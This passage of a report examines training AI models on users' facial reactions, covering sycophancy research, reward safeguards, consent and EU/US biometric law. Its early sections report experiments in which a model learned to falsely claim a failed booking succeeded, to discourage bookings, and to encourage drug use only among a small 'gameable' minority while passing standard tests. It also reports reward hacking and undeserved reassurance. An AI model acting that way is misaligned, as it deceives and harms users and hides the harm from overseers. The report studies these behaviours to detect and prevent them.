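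### Learning whom to manipulate

OpenAI's update flattered users in general. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can also learn to treat a few users badly and the rest well (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeated the training after each new round of conversations.

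In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Over several rounds, the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

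In another setting, users talked to the assistant as they would to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues made a small share of the users "gameable", meaning that they would reward such encouragement. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the assistant. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the text did not describe the gameable users as gullible, so other cues in the text were enough to distinguish them.

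Harm this rare is easy to miss. If an assistant gave bad advice to 2% of its users, a reviewer who read one conversation from each of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing none of it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to reveal the harm. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, which worked only partly. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even though the model scored better on the standard tests. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before each training round. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model then talked users out of booking more often, which is harder to detect.

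Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and chose settings where they expected trouble. They acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, but argue that it needs to be realistic for only a small minority of real users, because a small minority was enough to cause trouble in the simulations.

The booking result probably also applies to facial reactions. It depends on users not seeing the error, and someone who wrongly believes they have a ticket to New York will look as pleased as someone who has one. By the time they find out, the assistant will already have received the reward.

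An assistant trained on faces might also learn to target people, but this is less certain because it would need some way to recognise them. If the camera supplies only the reward, the assistant has to rely on what users write, as it did in this experiment. If software also describes the user's expression in the prompt, the assistant could compliment someone early in the conversation and use their reaction to decide how much to flatter them next.

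### Lower standards for everyone

When a model cannot recognise which users want flattery, it may flatter everyone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* using RLVER, a system that trains assistants to be empathetic. A language model plays a distressed user and reports an emotion score, which becomes the assistant's reward. This is probably the closest of these experiments to training on faces, because the reward is meant to represent how the user feels rather than a rating the user chose to give.

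In RLVER's standard set of 500 simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 0% to 50% and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on each mixture. They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. In half of the posts, readers had blamed the writer.

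The original model told 34% of the writers who were at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate at 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of these users raised it by about 3 or 4 points, depending on which language model judged the replies.

The trained models had not lost the ability to tell who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues showed this with signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge distinguishes two kinds of case from how readily the judge says yes. Let *H* be the share of blameless writers whom the model reassures, *F* the share of writers at fault whom it reassures, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then:

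*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

A higher *d*′ means that the model better distinguishes blameless writers from those at fault, and a lower *c* means that it reassures people more readily. The original model reassured 61% of blameless writers and 34% of those at fault, so *d*′ was about 0.69 and *c* about 0.07. When half of the training users wanted validation, *c* fell by about 0.46 and *d*′ rose by about 0.12. Those changes imply that the model would reassure more people in both groups, about 79% of blameless writers and 49% of those at fault.

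Asking for honesty did little or nothing to limit the rise in undeserved reassurance. Some versions of the posts ended with a request to say directly if the writer was in the wrong. In the models trained with validation-seeking users, undeserved reassurance rose by 11 points when posts included this request and by 13 points when they didn't.

The result changed when the model could see during training what the simulated users wanted. When users wanted validation, it then reassured them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It was stricter with everyone else. Williams and colleagues found similar targeting.

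Training on facial reactions would often resemble the version with hidden wishes. A developer would pool reactions from many people, and a reward model that scores answers from their text would have no information about whose smiles it was trained on. If a minority of users smiled mainly when the assistant agreed with them, the assistant might become more agreeable with people who wanted criticism, including people it had never filmed. The effect's size would depend on how many users react this way, which nobody has measured.

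Measuring reactions differently might not help much. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the emotion score with another model's rating of the whole conversation. The rating instructions did not mention agreement, and the rater could not see the emotion score. When the share of validation-seeking users rose from zero to 50%, undeserved reassurance to writers who asked for honesty still rose by 13 points, compared with 17 points under the emotion score. The rater probably picked up the users' preferences from their replies, which it could read.

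The controlled experiments used one main model and one family of simulated users, but Zhang and colleagues also examined publicly released models that other groups had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable models were more likely than the models they were built from to reassure writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The empathy-trained models also differed from their originals in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the user mix was the cause.

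### The case for learning from replies

Some of the evidence is favourable. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Listening to the Echo* that user reactions are a better reward for emotional support than expert-written checklists. A stock phrase such as "I'm sorry to hear that" can score highly on an empathy checklist while leaving the person feeling unheard, and their next message is more likely than the checklist to show this.

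In this method, the assistant writes several possible replies and a simulated user responds to each. Another model reads all the replies and responses together, ranks the replies and writes a critique of each. The assistant learns from the rankings. It also learns from the critique of the worst reply, by being trained to write as it would have if it had seen that critique first.

Human judges compared this assistant with a version that learned from an expert checklist instead of reactions. In 50 emotional support dialogues, they preferred the assistant trained on reactions 23 times and the other version 16 times, with ties in the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance. On an automated benchmark, the assistant trained on reactions scored slightly higher overall (2.27 against 2.18 out of 5) but slightly lower for resolving the user's problem (1.86 against 1.90).

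Facial reactions could replace only part of what the simulated users provided. A written response can explain what was wrong with a reply, and the critique depends on that explanation. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a user whose presentation went badly answers the assistant's sympathy by saying they just want to be confirmed. A disappointed face might have earned the sympathy a low score, but it could not have said what the user wanted instead. (The example also shows how a reward based on reactions can lead to validation, since the critique tells the assistant to confirm the user.)

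Simulated users also have an advantage over real ones, because designers can make them hard to please. In *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling upset users, the simulated user keeps scores for anger and trust and is instructed not to change them much for a single nice line. A generic gesture moves a score by 1 or 2 points, while a reply that deals with the user's actual concern moves it by 3 to 5. Developers have no such control over real users, who may smile at a nice line immediately.

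The form of the reward may also matter. *Echo-N1* (2025) compared two reward models for empathetic conversation. Training with a model that gave each reply a single numerical score led to severe reward hacking, while training with a generative reward model, which writes its judgement as text, remained stable. A smile score is also a single number, so it could have the same problem. This was only one comparison of two particular models, so it gives developers a reason to test a smile-based reward but not enough evidence to reject it.

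### Warmth and accuracy

Rewarding friendly answers would be fairly harmless if friendliness didn't affect correctness. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether it does. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to write in this style.

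The warm models gave wrong answers more often. On average, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, larger than most of the averages in its main results.)

The gap between the warm models' error rate and the originals' grew to 11.9 percentage points when users expressed sadness along with their question, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London.

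To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues then trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models mostly did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's general knowledge score fell. The warm models seem to have kept most of their abilities but become less willing to contradict people.

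The models in this study were trained to imitate warm replies. The training did not use user reactions, and nothing in it rewarded correct answers. A facial reward would encourage accuracy somewhat, since people sometimes notice mistakes and look displeased, and a developer would probably add a separate reward for correct answers. The study therefore does not predict how many errors a facial reward would cause, but it does show that warmth can reduce accuracy even when the training examples are supposed to contain the same facts. If facial rewards make an assistant warmer, its developer should measure accuracy again, including on questions from people who sound sad or have the facts wrong.

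Instructing the original models to be warm, without retraining them, also lowered their accuracy, but by a smaller amount and less consistently. A developer who wants a friendly assistant might therefore lose less accuracy by asking for warmth in the prompt than by training the model to be warm.

### Hume AI's two positions

Hume AI has supported two approaches to training. The first, advertised on the product page for its voice assistant, was to learn from users' reactions. In April 2024, Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we're sad or happy are coming* quoted the company's founder, Alan Cowen, explaining why. He said that "superficial human ratings and instructions" held AI systems back, and that a system learning directly from "proxies of human happiness" could work out what people want and update that knowledge with each new person.

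This was the strongest commercial claim for training on spontaneous reactions, but it concerned voices. According to a profile by Contrary Research, the assistant takes live audio, not video. The profile also says that a technique called "reinforcement learning from human expression" refines the system's output according to the preferred qualities of human voices. That could mean the system learns which voices people like, without being rewarded for making a particular user happy. Neither the product page nor the profile gives results showing whether learning from users' reactions made the assistant better.

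A more recent post, Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt*, bases the reward on human ratings. It argues that a prompt cannot make a voice model emotionally intelligent, because a model trained mainly to transcribe speech may have discarded the hesitation or strain in a speaker's voice. The model therefore has to learn to recognize such cues in training, which requires a reward for emotional quality.

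Hume AI sets three conditions for that reward. It must come from the audio, since a transcript leaves out much of what matters. It must rest on many people's judgements, tested for reliability, because there is no set of correct answers for whether a reply was emotionally appropriate. And it must be separate from the reward for completing the task, so that a model cannot make up for failing at one by doing well at the other. In the company's examples, a voice agent should not complete a booking by ignoring the customer's distress, or earn a high score for warmth while abandoning the booking.

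The argument for separate rewards is sound, and Meta's results support it. Han and colleagues added the rewards together with fixed weights, and the version with the highest weight on hearts received more hearts but became less helpful. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when helpfulness is already high. Keeping two scores does not prevent this problem by itself, because the developer still has to decide what to do when one rises and the other falls.

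The argument for raters is less complete. A rater who listens to the whole exchange and has no stake in being flattered may notice when an assistant is charming a customer instead of helping. But raters can like warmth too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that they may unintentionally reward it over correctness, which would teach models the same preference. Raters also have to guess how the customer felt, which is the one thing a reaction might reveal more directly.

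Hume AI has a commercial interest in both positions. It sells expression measurement, which a company would need in order to learn from users' reactions, and its post on training ends by inviting companies that train voice models to contact it. Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* also offers to evaluate other companies' voice models. The post argues that good emotional rewards are scarce and hard to build, a conclusion that benefits Hume AI because it builds them.

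The post does not mention the earlier approach, so it is not evidence that learning from reactions failed. The two approaches could also work together. Raters could judge whether the assistant had treated the user well in a sample of conversations, and a developer could check whether the users' facial reactions agreed with those judgements. If they did, the developer could use facial reactions to estimate how raters would judge the conversations that nobody had time to watch, at least until training changed how the assistant behaved.

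## Safeguards, consent and law

A developer can use facial reactions without training an assistant on them. The harder a system optimises for smiles, the more its answers can change to produce them, so the uses below are listed from least to most optimisation.

### Five uses of a facial reaction

In research measurement, volunteers try a finished assistant on camera, and the recordings are not used in training. The developer can learn where readers get stuck, which people seldom report. The risk is that the developer then releases whichever of two versions got more smiles, so that smiles begin to shape the product. This influence is weak because the developer is only choosing between existing versions, but it builds up over many releases. Han and colleagues suggest using predicted hearts to check new models before release, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy,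 instruction following and safety.

An assistant could also respond to a frown by asking, "Was that unclear?" The user's reply replaces the software's guess, so misreading a face leads only to an unnecessary question. Unnecessary questions could be common, though. Suppose 10% of answers confuse the user, and the software detects 40% of those cases but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In 1,000 answers, it would ask about 40 confusing ones and 90 clear ones. The developer could limit the questions to the strongest frowns, or show a small button instead.

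A filter uses reactions to pick conversations for human review. If 5% of all conversations contain a serious error but 10% of those with a strong frown do, reviewing 1,000 conversations with strong frowns would uncover about 100 errors, compared with 50 in a random sample of the same size. Reviewers still judge the answers, but they would seldom see errors that users had missed, and the developer might wrongly conclude that such errors were rare. Setting aside perhaps a third of the reviews for randomly chosen conversations would help. The filter also gives strangers conversations in which users may have been upset, so reviewers should get the text without the video.

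Adding reactions to the reward with a small weight is a bigger step, because a smile can then change the answers that every user receives. The likely gain is in tone, which tests of correctness do not measure, and the milder of Meta's two heart-trained chatbots suggests that the downside can be modest. But a score's influence depends on how much it varies between answers as well as on its weight, so smiles can have a large effect even with a small weight. Suppose quality has a weight of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the smile score has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical difference in quality then changes the reward by 0.09, and a typical difference in smiles by 0.10. A developer should put the scores on a common scale before choosing the weights. Even then, when two answers score equally on everything else, the one with the higher smile score will receive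 the higher reward.

Making users' facial reactions the main reward gives the developer the most training data, and it could suit jokes or bedtime stories, where enjoyment is the goal. In factual work, the rest of the training would do little to discourage flattery or hidden errors. A developer should use this approach only for entertainment, and should still check for problems such as jokes that get laughs through cruelty.

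### Technical safeguards

The last two uses need safeguards during training. One is to count the reaction only when an independent quality score is high:

*r* = *q* + λ*s* if *q* ≥ τ, and *r* = *q* otherwise

*q* is the quality score, *s* is the reaction score, λ is its weight and τ is the threshold. Suppose λ is 0.5 and τ is 0.7. A correct, plain answer with *q* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.90. A faulty but charming answer with *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9 would get 0.95 without the threshold, but gets 0.50 with it. Han and colleagues, who suggest a similar rule, expect their helpfulness model to accept a goodbye when the user is ready to leave, but not one repeated at every turn.

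The threshold prevents charm from making up for a failure that the quality score can detect, but it doesn't prevent quality from declining while staying above the threshold. An excellent, plain answer with *q* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.2 gets a reward of 1.05, while a barely adequate, charming one with *q* = 0.70 and *s* = 0.9 gets 1.15. A smaller λ reduces this problem.

Another safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the original model:

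*r*′ = *r* − β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

Here π₀ is the original policy, π is the new one and β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1 and flattering answers get a reward 0.2 higher than others, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

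A drift penalty guards against sudden leaps into strange behaviour, because something the original model wrote once in a million answers will still be very rare. It doesn't stop the new model from amplifying bad habits the original already had. If 10% of the original model's answers were flattering, the new model would flatter 45% of the time. Han and colleagues used a drift penalty, and their chatbot still learned to say goodbye too often.

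A developer can also stop training early when outside audits show that quality has begun to fall, even if the reward is still rising. The auditors should not see the smile scores, and their test questions should stay out of the training data. Audits catch a gradual decline that affects many answers, but they can miss harm to a small group, as when Williams and colleagues' model learned to give bad advice to 2% of simulated users. Detecting a small decline also requires grading many answers. For an 80% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88%, at the usual 5% significance level, auditors would need to grade about 3,800 answers from each version.

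Delayed outcomes help with errors that users discover later. The developer could withhold the reward for a smile until a week has passed and the spreadsheet total has proved correct. This would catch a formula that hides an error message, which might please the user until the accounts fail to balance. It would miss errors that nobody discovers, such as a cost left out of a budget that no one checks. Delayed outcomes can also be hard to connect to a particular answer. Han and colleagues predicted several kinds of user reaction well, but they caution that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the product, can be much harder to model.

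Training can also change what a smile means, for example if the assistant becomes funnier. To detect and correct for this, the developer can collect independent judgements of the new policy's answers after each round of training and use them to refit the reaction mapping. Refitting fails when the judges make the same mistake as the users. If the judges rate a confident but false explanation as good, the new mapping will treat users' pleased faces as evidence that the explanation was good.

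Finally, people react more in some situations than in others. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* offers a correction for signals such as copying an answer. It treats the observed reaction *Y* as a product:

*Y* = *Y*\* × *T*

*Y*\* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and *T* is 1 if the user is in a situation where they would show it. When there is no reaction, the method uses the prompt and the answer to estimate the chance that the user liked the answer anyway. For example, if the user has a 60% chance of liking an answer and a 30% chance of being ready to show it, the chance that they liked an answer that drew no reaction is

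0.6 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.51

In tests with simulated reactions on three collections of rated answers, a simpler model that counted every missing reaction as a dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in people's actual preferences. The corrected model explained 31%, 52% and 79%.

The correction adjusts for a bias toward the kinds of conversation in which people react, but not for differences between users, because its estimates depend only on the prompt and the answer. A developer could add information about each user, but would still have no reactions from people who never turn on the camera. The method also assumes that every observed reaction means approval. This is reasonable when the reaction is copying an answer, but not when it is smiling, since people also smile when they are frustrated.

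### Warning signs after release

After release, the developer should keep a randomly chosen group of users on the previous version for comparison. The clearest warning sign is a rise in favourable reactions without any improvement in the help users came for, as in this invented example.

| Measure | Previous version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean smile score | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Formulas that give the right total | 84% | 83% |
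| Answers that users had to correct | 12% | 13% |
| Users who regretted taking the advice a week later | 6% | 8% |

The developer should also track what share of the assistant's errors users notice. Auditors can find errors in a sample of conversations and check whether the user objected. If the share falls from half to a third, the assistant may have become better at hiding its errors, even if it makes no more of them than before.

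Gains concentrated in emotional conversations are another warning sign. Han and colleagues found this pattern by using a language model to sort users' prompts by purpose and comparing the change in hearts for each purpose. A developer could do the same with smiles. If smiles increase in casual chat but not in spreadsheet work, the assistant has probably become friendlier rather than more capable. Sorting by purpose also guards against a misleading average, which can rise just because people chat more.

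A change in tone may appear before any measured loss of quality. Han and colleagues detected such a change by reading replies and by using software that rates how positive a text is. Reply length barely changed, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed it. The researchers note that reading replies by hand does not scale and can miss subtler changes. Counting compliments, jokes, exclamation marks and follow-up questions would help. A warmer tone may be harmless, but it is a good reason to test accuracy again.

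If several of these signs appear together, the developer should return to the previous version, set the weight on reactions to zero and retrain. If the problems do not come back, the facial reward probably contributed to them.

### Consent and posing

People who know that their facial expressions train an assistant may change them. Some will pose, like the museum visitors who exaggerated their expressions when told that these would help train Mario. Others will dislike the camera and keep a straight face.

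Masking reduces the amount of data the developer gets, while posing makes each expression less informative. Suppose users frown at 20% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, making a frown four times as likely after a bad answer. If half the users start to hide their expressions, the rates fall to 10% and 2.5%, but a frown is still four times as likely after a bad answer. If instead one user in ten frowns at every answer to make the assistant briefer, the rates become 28% and 14.5%, and a frown is only about twice as likely after a bad answer.

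Cui and colleagues kept the purpose of their recordings vague to limit posing, but they obtained consent first and debriefed everyone afterwards. A company cannot keep the purpose vague to its customers for years, so it should fit its reaction mapping to data from people who have read the same notice as its customers and have used the assistant for several weeks.

Posing expressions gives users some control over the assistant, but a button marked "shorter" would give them the same control, and the developer would know what they meant. Cui and colleagues also point out that deliberate reactions can harm other people. For example, someone could manipulate a hospital robot that learns from reactions how to move through busy corridors, causing disruption for everyone else.

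They also warn that companies could record reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, then use them to infer people's beliefs or make the messages more persuasive. Someone who agrees to help improve spreadsheet answers has not agreed to these uses, so the company should ask for consent to each purpose separately.

Bystanders are harder to protect. A colleague may lean in to look at the screen, or a child may climb onto the user's lap, and the user cannot consent for the colleague. The software could stop measuring whenever it detects a second face. But if the user walks away and someone else sits down, the software can't tell that the person has changed without recognising faces, which would mean collecting more sensitive data than smiles and frowns. A safer design would turn the camera off whenever the face leaves the picture and have whoever is there turn it back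 on.

Processing the video on the user's device also reduces the risk. The device could calculate one score per answer, send only that score and delete the video immediately. The company then couldn't check whether a low score came from a real frown or a shadow, but it could test its software on recordings from volunteers who agreed to share them.

The device could also make each report less revealing by adding random errors. Suppose it reports truthfully whether the user smiled 75% of the time and reports the opposite the other 25%. If *p* is the true share of smiles, the share of reported smiles will be

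0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*)

The company can solve this for *p* and learn the average without being sure about any one person. If users smile at about 28% of answers, the company would need nearly five times as many reactions for the same precision.

The camera should be off by default, and users who leave it off should get the full service, with equally good answers. Those who agree to its use should be able to withdraw consent later. A company can easily delete someone's stored reactions, but it is hard to remove their influence from a model already trained on them. The company should explain this before asking for consent, and leave the deleted data out of all later training.

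### European law

Suppose a company sells the spreadsheet assistant in the European Union and the United States. When the camera is on, software estimates the user's satisfaction from their face, and the company trains the assistant on these estimates. In the EU, the most relevant rules come from the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

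| Rule | Applies from | Main effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 | The company needs a legal basis for recording and scoring faces |
| AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | The company must tell everyone whose emotions the software reads |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | 2 December 2027 | Adds duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight |

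The last date comes from an amendment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for emotion recognition, which were due to apply from August 2026. It left in force the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education.

That ban is a serious obstacle, because people often use spreadsheets at work. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission reads the ban as covering workers' emotions but not customers'. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) lists two of the Commission's examples of banned uses: a call centre that tracks employees' emotions through webcams, and a school that infers students' attention.

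An office worker who uses the assistant is arguably both a worker and the company's customer. The company could argue that it is not the employer and never shows the employer any scores. But its software would still be inferring a worker's emotions at work, so it should turn the feature off for business and school accounts. Personal accounts that people use for work would remain a legal risk. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation of the ban to the EU's Court of Justice.

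The company might try to avoid the emotion rules by measuring smiles without interpreting them. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that identifying a smile only becomes emotion recognition when the system concludes that the person is happy. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of a broadcaster that tracks how often its presenters smile at the camera, and does not class this as emotion recognition.

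The spreadsheet assistant is much closer to another example in the draft, a system that measures players' facial expressions to find which parts of a video game need improvement. The Commission classifies that system as high-risk because it infers emotions such as frustration and amusement. The AI Act's list of emotions also includes satisfaction, and the Commission warns companies not to evade the rules by calling an emotion an "attitude".

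A company that rewarded raw smile counts might have a better legal argument, but its training signal would be worse because it could not separate satisfied smiles from frustrated ones. A mapping fitted to whether the formula worked, with no estimate of the user's feelings, might also fall outside the definition. The company should not count on this, because none of the draft's examples of emotion recognition covers such a mapping. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

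Processing the video on the device would not avoid the high-risk rules under the draft. The Commission applies them to a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, even if only the wearer sees the results. Launching early might help more, because the amended Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But a company that keeps retraining its assistant could find it hard to show that the design has stayed the same.

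Outside work and education, the company can read emotions but has to inform people. In its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published shortly before this duty took effect, the European Commission says companies must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first exposure. One of its examples is a pop-up that appears before a computer game starts and tells players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions.

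The spreadsheet assistant could use a similar pop-up, but a colleague who leans in later would not see it, which is another reason to stop measuring when a second face appears. The duty also applies when a company stores the video and analyses it later.

Notice alone does not make the processing lawful, because the company must also comply with the GDPR, which requires it to explain why it is collecting the data. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify a particular person. A smile score linked to an account is personal data but doesn't usually fall into that category, because the company isn't using the face to identify the user. If the software also inferred a health condition, such as depression or facial paralysis, that would be health data, which is also specially protected. The AI Act's emotion rules apply whether or not a system is meant to identify anyone.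 Under the Commission's draft, they cover a call centre that judges customers' moods from their voices.

Consent is the most suitable legal basis for training on faces. Under the GDPR, people must give it freely and be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Since the assistant can fix a formula without a camera, consent would probably be invalid if the company denied service to people who refused. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system that the AI Act does not ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR.

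Privacy rules can also make it harder to check whether the software works equally well for everyone, because this may require knowing users' ethnicity or health conditions. The 2026 amendment helps by allowing more companies to use such data to find and correct bias in more systems. The permission applies only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards.

### US state biometric laws

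American law depends more on the state. Illinois poses the greatest legal risk to the spreadsheet assistant, because its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of face geometry and lets individuals sue. A company must explain in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and obtain a written release, which can be signed electronically. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data and may not sell it. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Under a 2024 amendment, a person can recover damages only once when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way.

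The facial landmarks that software uses to measure a smile look a lot like a scan of face geometry. A company could argue that it doesn't use them to identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California accepted a similar argument, ruling that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not cover face data that could not identify a person. Illinois courts do not have to follow that decision.

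On-device processing may help more in Illinois than in Europe. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected claims over face and fingerprint data that stayed on users' devices and under their control. The spreadsheet assistant's maker would be in a weaker position than Apple, because the assistant would send it a score based on the user's face.

Texas also requires notice and consent before a company captures face geometry for a commercial purpose. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Since January 2026, Texas has exempted biometric data used to develop or train AI, unless the system is meant to identify specific people. The spreadsheet assistant would probably qualify for that exemption. Washington's 2017 biometric law covers only data used to identify a specific person, so it probably would not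 apply either, but the state's health-data law could apply if the software inferred something about a user's health.

A company selling the assistant across the United States would probably find it simplest to follow the Illinois rules everywhere. Each user would sign a release before the camera turned on, but it would not cover anyone else who came into view.
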